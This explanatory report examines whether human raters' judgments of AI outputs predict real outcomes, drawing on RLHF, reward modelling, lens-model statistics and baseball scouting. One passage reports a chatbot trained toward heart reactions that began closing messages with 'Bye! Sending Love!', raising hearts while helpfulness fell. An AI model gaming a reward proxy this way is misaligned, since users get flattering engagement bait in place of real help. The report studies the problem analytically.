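# How well human raters' intuitive judgments of AI outputs predict results, and what baseball scouting suggests

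## What raters judge, and what it means for a judgment to fail

In human evaluation, people score or compare what an AI system produces, such as an answer, a summary, a piece of code or a research idea. Developers use the results to train models, choose between versions before a release, and rank models publicly. In this report, a rater is anyone who gives such a judgment, whether a paid annotator, a specialist or an ordinary user who taps a thumbs-up.

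Raters seldom see the result their judgment is supposed to predict. Someone comparing two medical answers can see which is longer and which sounds more confident, but usually never learns whether a patient who followed the advice got better. A feature the judge can observe at the time is a cue, and the later result is the outcome. Baseball scouts have the same problem, since they can see a young pitcher's height immediately but must wait years to see his career. Baseball keeps records of careers, so researchers can check which cues predicted the outcome, but nobody has yet done the equivalent for most AI ratings.

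### From a rating to a trained model

The simplest way to collect a rating is to show someone one answer and ask for a number. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a sample scale on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Developers more often ask for a preference comparison, in which the rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one, sometimes also indicating how strong the preference is. Some early projects used eight levels of strength but then recorded only which answer won, so a very slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Winning means only that the rater judged the answer better than the other one shown. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and a rater can properly prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers.

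In a working product the ratings come from users, who can tap a thumb or an emoji but mostly don't. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot drew a heart, or "Love", reaction. The hearts were concentrated in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where users were bonding with the AI, which are a small and unusual part of what people use a chatbot for. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot, built on Llama models, whose developers modelled a wider range of signals: hearts, thumbs up and down, written feedback, and whether the user kept talking within ten minutes. To choose training examples, they used only the thumbs-up and whether the user kept talking.

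Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns judgments like these into behaviour. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. They collect preference comparisons on its answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard link between scores and choices:

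P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so if raters lean towards longer answers, those answers get higher scores, and the training that follows will tend to produce more of them.

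Public rankings are based on the same kind of vote. Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) compare answers from two models and pick one or declare a tie. Arena then uses the same formula to fit a single score for each model to the votes, and ranks the models by score.

Human raters no longer do all of this work. AI judges can supply preference data, and in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer, developers can train models on the results of those checks. Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, though the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public. So human judgment matters most where no automatic check exists, but the lack of a check also makes it hardest to tell whether the judgment was good.

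### Agreement and accuracy

Judgments are reliable when two raters give the same answer the same mark, or one rater gives it the same mark twice, and valid when they predict the outcome. Reliability is much easier to measure, since it needs only a second rater and no wait for the outcome, and people tend to report it as though reliable judgments must also be valid.

Agreement among raters is often low. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An AI judge matched the humans' most common label more often on items where the humans agreed with one another. Such disagreement limits how well one rater's score can predict results, because a score that is mostly noise can't track anything closely. But high agreement doesn't guarantee that scores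 will predict results.

*NepPlural* (2026) used three AI models (versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude) as raters and required them to assign a persona to every comment in a set about Nepali migration. The models agreed with one another, but against human reference labels they scored only 0.47 to 0.49 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A human annotator scored 0.80. Taking the models' majority vote raised the score only to 0.50. When allowed to abstain, the models scored 0.67 to 0.75. They had mostly picked the right persona when a comment had one, but they also found personas in comments where the human annotators saw none. The wording of the task had pushed all three into this mistake, so comparing their answers with one another would not have exposed it.

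The reference labels in that study are still human opinions. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study that used a real outcome, how long patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, survived. Three pathologists graded the severity of the disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their grades and the number of months the patients lived was −0.001, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. In another study in the collection, 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure and reached a correlation of 0.62, but the outcome they were predicting was a single physician's judgment. Two studies of different diseases can't prove much, but it is probably easier to predict another person's opinion than a patient's survival.

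It's also unclear why the correlation was zero. The slides may have held little information about survival, in which case nobody could have done better, or the information may have been there and the pathologists attended to the wrong features. We can't tell which from one correlation between judgments and outcomes.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes a judge who cannot see the outcome and has to infer it from a set of cues. Each cue's relation to the outcome is called its cue validity, and its influence on the judge's rating is called its cue weight. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, trace the idea back to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, and credit Kenneth Hammond with extending it from visual perception to professional judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists had estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features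 of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots. Hammond compared these estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test and found a median correlation of 0.47.

To put numbers on the two sides, fit two linear equations to the same set of cases. One predicts the outcome from the cues, and the other predicts the rating from the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that joins them:

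r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the correlation between ratings and outcomes, the thing everyone wants to know.
- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear prediction of it from the cues. It belongs to the task. If it is low, even a perfect user of these cues will do badly.
- Rs is the correlation between the ratings and the best linear prediction of them from the cues. It is low when the judge is erratic, or relies on something that the researcher did not record.
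- G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly in proportion to their validity.
- C is the correlation between the leftovers, meaning the part of the outcome and the part of the rating that the cues fail to explain.

C matters even though it is usually small, because a hunch that works but that nobody has managed to write down as a cue would show up there. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.03 in tasks where the researcher gave judges the cues, and 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or read the cues for themselves. They take the difference as a sign that judges were using information the researchers had left out. People rating AI answers also have to find the cues for themselves.

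People have some skill at this. Over 259 judgment tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth report an average r of 0.55, with G at 0.81, Re at 0.79 and Rs at 0.80. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* reports a lower average r of 0.42 across 29 studies, and only 0.22 for the studies in psychology. The results are less encouraging for people who rate AI outputs, because G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more, and even a short AI answer contains many more than three.

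To see how the parts combine, suppose that raters judge research answers and that two cues matter, the answer's length and its checked sources. Checked sources are the number of citations the rater has looked up and found sound. Suppose also that the cues are uncorrelated and C is 0.

| Cue | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Checked sources | 0.10 | 0.40 |

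When the cues are uncorrelated, multiplying across each row and adding the products gives the correlation between the ratings and the outcome. Here it is 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.0625, or about 0.06. The full equation gives the same figure, with Re = √(0.05² + 0.40²) ≈ 0.40, Rs = √(0.45² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.46 and G ≈ 0.34. If the raters swapped their weights, with 0.10 for length and 0.45 for sources, the correlation would be 0.005 + 0.18, or about 0.19, three times as high. The increase would come entirely from G, which would rise from 0.34 to almost 1. The raters would be no more consistent (Rs would still be 0.46), and the answers would be no easier to judge.

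If the raters had kept their bad weights but applied them with perfect consistency, Rs would be 1 and r would be G·Re, about 0.14. According to *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, lens-model research has shown that inconsistency typically limits human judgment more than bias does. That is plausible for tasks where G is already around 0.8, but it doesn't hold in this example. Correcting the weights would give a higher r (0.19) than perfect consistency would (0.14), and doing both would give 0.40.

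### When only the winners have outcomes

A weak correlation can also result from a sampling problem that statisticians call range restriction. Outcomes usually exist only for cases that somebody selected. Players whom clubs pass over have no professional careers to measure, and users never try the model version that lost in testing. The ratings of the selected cases cluster near the top, and the correlation within that narrow range is weaker than it would be across all the cases.

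Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants to a course and admitted the top 20% on the sum of an entrance test and school grades. The test correlated 0.57 with later success among all applicants, but only 0.37 among those admitted. Anyone who looked only at the admitted students would have underestimated how well the test predicted success. The psychologist Cyril Burt called this mistake a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century ago.

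The standard correction comes from R. L. Thorndike:

corrected r = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the selected cases and u is the full spread of the ratings divided by the observed spread, both as standard deviations. Say that ratings correlate 0.15 with outcomes among released outputs, and that ratings of all the candidate outputs were twice as spread out. Then u = 2, and the corrected figure is 0.30/√1.0675, or about 0.29. A correlation of exactly zero stays at zero whatever u is.

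The formula requires a straight-line relation with the same amount of scatter along the whole line, as Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*. It also requires a reliable figure for the full spread. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* objects that few of the original studies in its field reported one, so later analysts had to extrapolate. The objection is fair, because an estimate of u that overstates the restriction can make a poor judge look reasonably good.

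A further problem usually has the opposite effect. The formula fits cases where the rating itself decided who was selected, which Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, argue is rare. Selection mostly depends on something else related to the rating, such as a mixture of scores and unrecorded impressions, and the simple formula then tends to correct too little. Selecting on a mixture can distort individual cues even more. In the simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, test scores and grades were unrelated among all applicants but correlated −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone with poor grades had needed an excellent test score to get in. Grades had a true correlation of 0.20 with success, but in that set-up the correlation works out as slightly negative among those admitted, so selection alone can make a useful cue look harmful.

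### Wrong weights and wrong measurements

Even after we account for the sample, a rating can fail because raters rely on a useless cue, because they ignore a useful one, or because everyone agreed to measure the wrong thing.

Relying on a useless cue gets most of the attention, and developers can look for it directly. *CharacterFlywheel* compared length, formatting and emoji use in winning and losing answers to catch stylistic habits before training could amplify them. This comparison measures only how much a cue sways raters. Determining whether the cue is useless also requires data on outcomes, since a longer answer may be longer because it is more complete.

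Ignoring a useful cue leaves no such trace in the ratings, and it can reduce accuracy more. If the invented raters stopped using length alone, r would drop slightly, from 0.06 to about 0.04, because length did carry a little information. If they kept using length but gave sources equal weight, r would rise to about 0.19. Nearly all of these raters' loss in accuracy comes from neglecting sources.

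But averaging the scores of many such raters, or fitting a reward model to all their choices, cancels most of the random variation and leaves the shared weights. The averaged rating correlates about 0.14 with the outcome if it includes length and 0.40 if it doesn't. So a bias that does almost no harm in one person's scores can do serious harm in a model built from thousands of people's scores, and a developer who tested raters one at a time would probably miss it.

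Judgments can also fail by accurately predicting the wrong measurement. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict heart reactions. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated 0.95 with the rate at which users later gave hearts. When the researchers then trained a chatbot with a strong weight on that score, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell. Pushed too far, this training led the model to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Better cue weights would not have fixed this problem, since the prediction was already close to perfect. The researchers had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with later use. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But later use is also a proxy, since people can return to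 a chatbot that has not helped them.

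## Baseball scouts on height, build and hustle

Baseball clubs pay scouts to watch high-school, college and minor-league players and estimate how good they will be years later. Scouts record these estimates as numbers on a common scale.

A scout grades each of a player's skills, or tools, from 20 to 80, with 50 as the major-league average. Ten points represent one standard deviation, according to *Trouble with the Curve* (Danovitch, 2019). If ability follows a normal curve, about 16% of major leaguers deserve a 60 or better for a given tool, and only about one in 740 deserves an 80. *How Predictive is the 20-80 Scale in Baseball?* (Aldridge and Robinson, 2018) lists a position player's five tools as hitting for average, hitting for power, speed, fielding and throwing arm. Pitchers get a grade for each type of pitch and another for control. Most grades describe the player a scout expects to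 see in a few years. Some reports grade present and future ability separately. FanGraphs' *Evaluating the 2016 Prospects* gave every tool a current grade, a likely future grade, and a ceiling that the player had about a 10% chance of passing.

Scouts also give an overall grade, which the Cincinnati Reds called overall future potential. Danovitch reprints a table that converts this grade to wins above replacement (WAR), the number of wins a player adds in a season compared with a readily available substitute. In the table, a hitter with an overall 50 is an average everyday player worth about two wins, a 60 is an All-Star worth 3.4 to 4.9, and an 80 is worth more than seven. The website Baseball Prospectus publishes a version of WAR called WARP.

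Scouts used height, build and hustle, which are not among the five tools, as cues to how a player's tools would develop and whether he would last.

### Taller pitchers

In 1993 the Los Angeles Dodgers traded away Pedro Martínez, who was 5 feet 11 inches tall, because their manager thought he was too small to be a starting pitcher. He became one of the best starters in the game. Greenberg (2010) begins *Does a Pitcher's Height Matter?* with that trade, then tests the belief behind it, that tall pitchers are more effective and more durable. Scouts also called tall, lean youngsters "projectable", meaning they would probably throw harder as they got older.

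Greenberg studied starters who pitched enough innings to qualify for the earned-run-average title in at least one season from 1990 to 2007, and relievers who appeared in at least 45 games in a season while starting fewer than ten. For each group, he fitted a line predicting each of six pitching measures from height. In the results below, R² is the share of the variation between pitchers that the line accounts for. The p-value is the chance of finding a relation at least that strong if none existed, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

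| Measure | Starters, R² | Starters, p | Relievers, R² | Relievers, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikeouts per nine innings | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| Walks per nine innings | 0.0001 | 0.82 | 0.0007 | 0.48 |
| Strikeouts per walk | 0.0006 | 0.61 | 0.00003 | 0.89 |
| Home runs per nine innings | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.0008 | 0.46 |
| Walks and hits per inning | 0.0003 | 0.73 | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| Earned-run average | 0.00001 | 0.94 | 0.0026 | 0.19 |

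The largest R², 0.005, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07. Fitting curves instead of straight lines didn't help much. A high p-value can't prove that no relation exists, though Greenberg sometimes writes as if it did. But the R² and p-values together imply a sample of roughly 400 starters, which makes a true correlation between height and strikeouts much above 0.17 unlikely.

Club executives most often cited durability as their reason for preferring tall pitchers, but height was no better at predicting durability. It accounted for at most 0.3% of the variation in innings pitched (p = 0.31 for starters and 0.19 for relievers). It also had no detectable relation to how many seasons a pitcher lasted as a regular starter (p = 0.98) or reliever (p = 0.45). Among pitchers who went on the disabled list between 1994 and 2007, Greenberg found no link between height and the number of stays,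 either overall (p = 0.63) or for serious arm injuries (p = 0.82). Taller pitchers in this injured group appeared in slightly fewer games (R² = 0.006, p = 0.0018), the opposite of what scouts would have expected.

All these pitchers had already succeeded, but a club choosing an 18-year-old wants to know who will succeed. So Greenberg also followed pitchers selected from 1985 to 2002 in the amateur draft, where clubs take turns picking players and try to take the best first. "Established" pitchers are those who met the standard for starters or relievers described above. The figures are p-values for a relation with height.

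| Result | All pitchers | Right-handers | Left-handers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round of the draft | about 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Highest level reached | 0.21 | 0.22 | too few data |
| Became an established pitcher | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Became an established starter | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.45 |
| Became an established reliever | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Clubs drafted taller pitchers earlier, but those pitchers advanced no further than shorter ones. If the preference for height had been sound, the taller pitchers should have done better, especially since clubs tend to be more patient with early picks.

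Range restriction threatens this comparison less than the correlations with strikeouts, because the draft order and the careers belong to the same players. Short pitchers may have had to be unusually good in other ways to get drafted at all, but clubs could see those other qualities and still took them later than their careers warranted. However, Greenberg left out effect sizes. With enough pitchers, even a mild preference for height would produce a p-value near one in a trillion, and a mild preference might make too small a difference to careers to detect. Scouts probably gave height more weight than it deserved, but we can't say how much more.

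Greenberg notes that he studied only players good enough to be draft picks, so his results don't settle whether height helps young pitchers in general. If heights were twice as spread out among all candidates as among established starters, the standard correction would raise the correlation from 0.07 to about 0.14, which is still small. But clubs didn't select on height alone. If they demanded a better fastball from a short pitcher than from a tall one, the short pitchers in the sample would have better fastballs, which could hide a real advantage of height.

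### Who gets to start

The exception in the draft results is that taller pitchers were more likely to become established starters. Some of this could be luck, because Greenberg's main tables contain 28 tests of height, excluding draft round. Even if height never mattered, 28 independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.005 or lower about 13% of the time.

Greenberg suspects that short pitchers got fewer chances to start because clubs had already decided they couldn't do the job. Brad Steil, then director of baseball operations for the Minnesota Twins, suggested to him that more tall pitchers than short ones might meet the minimum standard for a major-league starter. Greenberg replies that short pitchers match tall ones in walks, innings and injuries, so opportunity must explain the difference. But he measured this among pitchers who had already established themselves, so we can't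 learn much from it about those who never did.

Left-handers offer a partial test of the opportunity explanation. Greenberg says clubs relax their height standards for left-handers because there are so few of them. If opportunity is the explanation, height should matter less to a left-hander's chances of starting, and it had no detectable relation to them (p = 0.45). However, the group is small, so the test is weak, and clubs also drafted taller left-handers earlier, so they can't have relaxed their standards much.

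If Greenberg is right, whether a pitcher becomes a starter is a poor test of scouts' judgment. Clubs decide who starts, and if they prefer tall pitchers, height will predict who starts whether or not it helps pitchers get batters out. Minor-league results from before a club moved a pitcher to relief would be a fairer test.

### Later studies of height

Gritsch and Snyder's *Should Baseball Managers Consider a Pitcher's Size?* (2016) used data from the 2013 major-league season and found little evidence that height or weight improved pitching. In some of their estimates taller pitchers did worse, though most were not statistically significant. They report that over 90% of pitchers since 1960 have been at least six feet tall, which leaves few shorter ones to compare.

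The Hardball Times, a site run by FanGraphs, replied directly to Greenberg in *The Increasing Importance of Pitcher Height*, which compares how often batters swung and missed against starters of different heights. From 2008 to 2015, the rate was nearly the same at every height, apart from a slight dip at 6 feet 1 and 6 feet 2. From 2016 to 2018, it peaked near 6 feet 4 and was lower for both shorter and taller starters. Relievers showed no such pattern.

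The advantage came from two pitches that pitchers were throwing more often, the curveball and the four-seam fastball (the standard straight one). Tall pitchers didn't spin the ball any faster. Four-seam fastballs averaged 2,271 revolutions per minute for pitchers who were 6 feet 4 and 2,307 for those 5 feet 11 or shorter. The article offers a "wild hunch" that 6 feet 4 is the best height for a curveball that breaks just enough.

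There are reasons to doubt the hump. The author looked for it after noticing that the best current pitchers were tall, and readers objected that a few stars could account for it. Only about 20 to 25 starters in the later period were 5 feet 11 or shorter. Still, the analysis doesn't really conflict with Greenberg's, because its flat result for 2008 to 2015 agrees with Greenberg's results for 1990 to 2007. If the hump is real, the validity of height as a cue changed within a few years because pitchers changed what they threw. A scout who insisted on tall starters would have been wrong in 1995 and, without learning anything new, partly right by 2018, though still wrong to prefer a pitcher of 6 feet 8 to one of 6 feet 4.

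### The Cincinnati reports

Clubs normally keep scouting reports secret, but a former member of the Reds' front office gave the sports site The Ringer a database of more than 73,000 of them, covering 1991 to 2003. *What we learned from our unprecedented access…* (Lindbergh and Arthur, 2019) compared the grades with how the players turned out. Danovitch describes the grades' correlations with performance and career length as moderate.

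Some of the shortfall came from how scouts used the scale. Some scouts were habitually generous and others strict, as The Ringer (2019) recounts in the last part of its series. That weakens the correlation between grades and results in a combined file, even if every scout ranks his own players well. Suppose each scout's grades have a standard deviation of 4 points, the scouts' average grades have a standard deviation of 3, and all the scouts see equally good players. Pooling their reports then lowers a correlation of 0.50 within each scout's reports to 0.40.

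Scouts were also reluctant to take risks, so their overall grades bunched near the middle. In a 1988 White Sox report, reprinted by Baseball Prospectus, the scout's words were much more informative than his number. He called Frank Thomas, a future Hall of Famer, the "Top bat around" but gave him an overall grade of 52, which he raised to 55 later that year.

Danovitch tested whether the words in scouting reports predict which players reach the majors. He took nearly 10,000 public reports from MLB.com and FanGraphs, hid the players' names and all the numbers, and trained text classifiers on what remained. The better classifier scored 69%, the average of its accuracy on players who made it and its accuracy on players who didn't. Guessing would score 50%. The descriptions therefore carry information, though some of it may come from players' recent results, which the writers often mention.

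The Reds' file is also missing many unfavorable reports. Think_Long's (2019) post on the forum MetaFilter, *Everyday type player. Alot like Noochie Varner*, quotes the source of the database as saying that the club "stupidly" never insisted on reports about players whom scouts didn't like. A cross-checker, a senior scout who gives a second opinion on a local scout's finds, would often see a player, dislike him and write nothing. If the local scout had given that player a 55 and the cross-checker thought he was a 40, the file contains only the 55. The missing low grades narrow the range, which probably makes the correlations look weaker than they should. Scouts also appear to have agreed more than they did, and the file omits the cross-checker's correct rejections.

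A gap like this can even make a bad sign look like a good one. In Danovitch's data, reports that discussed an injury, usually one requiring elbow surgery, were more likely to belong to players who reached the majors, even though such surgery is not good for pitchers. Danovitch suggests that players who never recovered had dropped out of sight, so nobody wrote about them.

### Physique, fastballs and hustle

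Ben Davis, a catcher, looked the way scouts thought a ballplayer should. According to The Ringer (2019), Reds scouts wrote more than once that he had "Gods body", and none of their 18 reports advised against acquiring him. The San Diego Padres took him with the second pick of the 1995 draft. In the majors, he hit 22% worse than the league average and was worth 3.2 WARP over his career. The scouts were right about his throwing arm, and several were willing to believe that he would become a good hitter too.

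Scouts also underrated some players who seemed soft or lazy. When Eric Chávez was 18, a Reds scout wrote that he had a "soft body" and "lacks hustle", and concluded that he couldn't help the club. Chávez finished with 39.3 WARP. Another scout watched the 20-year-old Albert Pujols in June 2000, reported "Lazy out of box. No hustle." and advised the Reds not to acquire him. Pujols finished with 109.5 WARP, more than anyone else with such a report in the file. The scout had noticed that the ball jumped off Pujols's bat and that he made hard, solid contact, but let other things outweigh this useful cue.

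These stories are memorable partly because The Ringer chose reports that turned out to be wrong. The other six reports on Pujols, for instance, did not reject him. MLB.com collected successes instead in *10 scouting reports that saw greatness coming*, which includes Ken Griffey Jr. The Ringer also lists all 25 players in the Reds' file who earned at least 20 WARP and had at least one report in which a scout advised against acquiring them. These players had 249 reports in total, and 75 of them, or 30%, were rejections. Players needed at least one rejection to make the list, so the rejection rate for future stars in general must have been lower.

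We also can't learn from the stories whether hustle predicts anything, because that would require comparing many players who hustled with many who didn't. Davis's file suggests that even this comparison could mislead. In the 1990s, scouts filling in the box for his aggression wrote "Competitor" and "Leader". By the early 2000s, after he had hit worse than expected, they were writing "Questionable" and "Dog". He may have changed, or the scouts may have been looking for a way to explain his hitting. If scouts base their ratings of a player's character on results they have already seen, character will appear to predict those results even when it doesn't.

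Effort that scouts can't see from the stands may also matter. In ten of eleven reports on Travis Hafner, a slow and clumsy fielder, scouts advised the Reds to avoid him. From 2004 to 2006 he hit 67% better than the league average. Hafner told The Ringer that the scouts had described his flaws accurately, and that he had fixed them by watching video, questioning other hitters and rebuilding his swing.

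### Speed, power and the ability to hit

The fastball is a better cue than physique, but scouts trusted it too much. Jeff Schmidt, a first-round pick of the California Angels in 1992, threw 96 miles an hour when few others did. One Reds scout was sure that "someone can teach him the breaking ball". Nobody did, and Schmidt pitched eight innings in the majors, with two strikeouts and eight walks. Bobby Witt, the third pick in 1985, threw just as impressively and had terrible control in college. He walked five batters per nine innings in the majors, but he lasted 16 seasons and earned roughly 15 WAR, far more than most first-round picks do.

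The Reds' scouts recorded ten pitchers who reached 100 miles an hour. All ten pitched in the majors, though several were already there when the scouts timed them. Their careers ranged from Randy Johnson's, which put him in the Hall of Fame, to Nick Neugebauer's few games for Milwaukee. So a very fast pitch is a good sign that a pitcher will get a chance in the majors, but a much weaker sign of how well he will do there. Spin also affects how hard a fastball is to hit. FanGraphs found that in 2017 and 2018 batters missed about 11% of the four-seam fastballs they swung at when the ball was spinning at 1,700 revolutions per minute, and about 31% at 2,700. Scouts in the 1990s had radar guns, which measured speed but not spin.

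For position players, Aldridge and Robinson compared tool grades from *Baseball America*'s lists of the top 100 prospects for 2013 and 2015 to 2017 with early major-league results. Grades for speed, power and defence had strong, statistically significant relationships with the matching statistics. The grade for hitting for average was the weakest predictor. Aldridge and Robinson point out that scouts can judge speed and power during warm-ups and that these abilities change little, whereas minor-league pitchers often aren't good enough to expose the weaknesses in a player's swing.

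When they used all five grades together to predict WAR per 162 games, each tool had a positive but statistically insignificant relation with it. The simple sum of the five grades had a statistically significant relation. This suggests that adding up the grades has some predictive value, but their sample was small and covered only highly regarded prospects, so it doesn't show that the tools matter equally.

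Keith Law, who worked for the Toronto Blue Jays from 2002 to 2006, thinks it is. He told The Ringer that the club had simply averaged the five tools, although its general manager didn't care whether a player could run. Take two invented players:

| Player | Hit | Power | Speed | Field | Arm | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | 35 | 35 | 80 | 55 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
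| Hitter | 60 | 60 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 49 | 54.5 |

The weighted average counts hitting and power at 35% each and the other three tools at 10% each, which is closer to what Law's general manager wanted. Under the simple average, the athlete looks like an above-average regular and the hitter falls just short of average. Under the weighted average, the same grades make them trade places.

Aldridge and Robinson draw almost the opposite lesson, and suggest that clubs might put less emphasis on the hit grade because it is so hard to get right. Both views make sense because an ability can matter a lot and still be hard for scouts to judge. If a grade is related to a player's career value only through the ability it measures, its correlation with career value is the grade's correlation with the ability multiplied by the ability's correlation with career value. For example, if hitting ability correlates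 0.7 with career value but scouts' hit grades correlate only 0.3 with hitting ability, the grades correlate 0.21 with career value. Speed might correlate only 0.3 with career value, but if speed grades correlate 0.9 with speed, they correlate 0.27 with career value and predict it better than hit grades do. Doubling the accuracy of the hit grades would raise their correlation with career value to 0.42, while even perfect speed grades would reach only 0.3.

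### Hank Sargent

Hank Sargent seems to have been a scout of this kind. He joined the Reds in 1997 and wrote almost 400 reports on amateurs and more than 1,250 on professionals in two years. The Ringer found that his grades, especially for hitters, correlated unusually strongly with players' careers. He said that the Reds at that time drafted players who could run and throw and assumed they could learn to hit. Sargent disagreed with this approach because he thought players who didn't hit wouldn't play in the major leagues.

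He had brought a system from the Montreal Expos that set different priorities for each position. A catcher's speed and a first baseman's arm hardly matter, for example. In lens model terms, the system matched the weight of each cue to its validity at each position, which a single average for all players can't do. Scouts also didn't have to work out the right weights themselves at every game.

Sargent also used more of the scale, and the standard deviation of his grades was consistently higher than that of the Reds' staff as a whole, sometimes by as much as 50%. Before the 1998 draft, he gave Adam Dunn an overall grade of 60.7, while the other five Reds scouts who reported on Dunn averaged 52.2. Dunn became one of the leading home-run hitters of his generation. Sargent complained that scouts who didn't use the full scale ended up with dozens of players at 52 and dozens more at 53.

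Spreading out the grades makes them more accurate if a scout's real opinions spread out while his random errors stay the same size. Stretching every grade evenly away from 50 leaves the correlation unchanged, and a scout with no real opinions gains nothing by scattering his grades widely. If opinions and random errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points, a correlation of 0.50 between opinions and careers becomes a correlation of 0.35 between grades and careers. If the standard deviation of the opinions is 3 instead, the correlation between grades and careers is 0.42.

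The Ringer singled Sargent out because his correlations were high, so some of his lead over the other scouts may be luck, though luck matters less across more than 1,600 reports. It is also unclear which of his habits helped most. He felt less qualified than his colleagues because he had never played professionally, and he reviewed his grades every year to find his mistakes. More than two decades later, he was still annoyed that in 1994 he had rated Mike Peeples, who spent his career in the minors, above the future All-Star Nomar Garciaparra.

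## Catcher framing and what scouts added to the statistics

The Reds' scouts filed 13 reports on the catcher José Molina through 2003 and advised the club to avoid him in all of them. They gave the same advice in seven of their eight reports on another catcher, David Ross. Both men went on to earn more than 20 WARP, according to The Ringer, and both excelled at framing, which the scouts had barely mentioned. In two of the reports on Molina, scouts briefly praised his receiving, and they described Ross as a "Solid receiver" who "Frames ok". In a ranking of 120 catchers by framing from 2008 to 2018, Molina was in the top three and Ross was fourth.

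Framing means receiving a borderline pitch so that the umpire calls it a strike. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire, who stands behind the catcher, decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over home plate. Three strikes put the batter out and four balls send him to first base, so each call changes his chances. In 2025, batters had an OPS of .806 after a first-pitch ball and .607 after a first-pitch strike, according to Major League Baseball's guide *Catcher Framing*. OPS combines reaching base with hitting for power.

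Catchers knew that technique mattered. In *The Art of Catching*, the former major-league catcher Brent Mayne advised them to catch the ball firmly and stop the glove at once, like a gymnast sticking a landing. But nobody knew how many extra strikes good technique gained until ballparks had cameras that recorded where each pitch crossed the plate.

### Mike Fast's measurement

The first analysts to use the camera data found an effect so large that Mike Fast, writing for Baseball Prospectus in 2011, called it "almost unbelievable". He thought pitchers deserved some of the credit. A few, such as Tom Glavine, regularly got strikes on pitches several inches off the plate, and anyone who caught Glavine often would look like a brilliant framer. Fast separated the two effects in four steps, using pitches from 2007 to 2011:

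1. For each pitcher, count the extra strikes (pitches outside the zone that umpires called strikes) and subtract the extra balls (pitches inside the zone that they called balls). Divide by the number of called pitches, meaning those at which the batter didn't swing. The result is the pitcher's baseline.
2. Calculate the same rate for each pairing of that pitcher with a catcher, and subtract the baseline.
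3. Add up the differences for each catcher across all his pitchers.
4. Multiply the catcher's net extra strikes by 0.13, the average number of runs that another analyst, Dan Turkenkopf, had found a changed call to be worth.

Suppose a pitcher gets 3 extra strikes per 100 called pitches overall, but 5 with one catcher. Over 1,000 called pitches together, the catcher gets credit for the difference of 20 strikes, worth 2.6 runs.

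Molina ranked first, with 73 runs gained, and Ryan Doumit ranked last, with 66 lost. Ten runs are worth roughly one win. Molina's total equals about 560 extra strikes in 18,788 called pitches, or a little over two per game. A scout who watched him for three games would have had to notice six or seven strike calls that an average catcher wouldn't have got, without knowing exactly where the pitches had gone. It isn't surprising that scouts missed this, or that they paid more attention to a catcher's throwing arm.

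The ratings were fairly consistent. Fast pooled the 2008 and 2010 seasons and compared them with 2009 and 2011 combined. For the 39 catchers with enough pitches in both pools, the ratings correlated at about 0.7. To allow for luck, he recommended adding 4,500 pitches of average performance to each catcher's record. That would shrink Molina's gain to about 59 runs and Doumit's loss to about 55, both still large.

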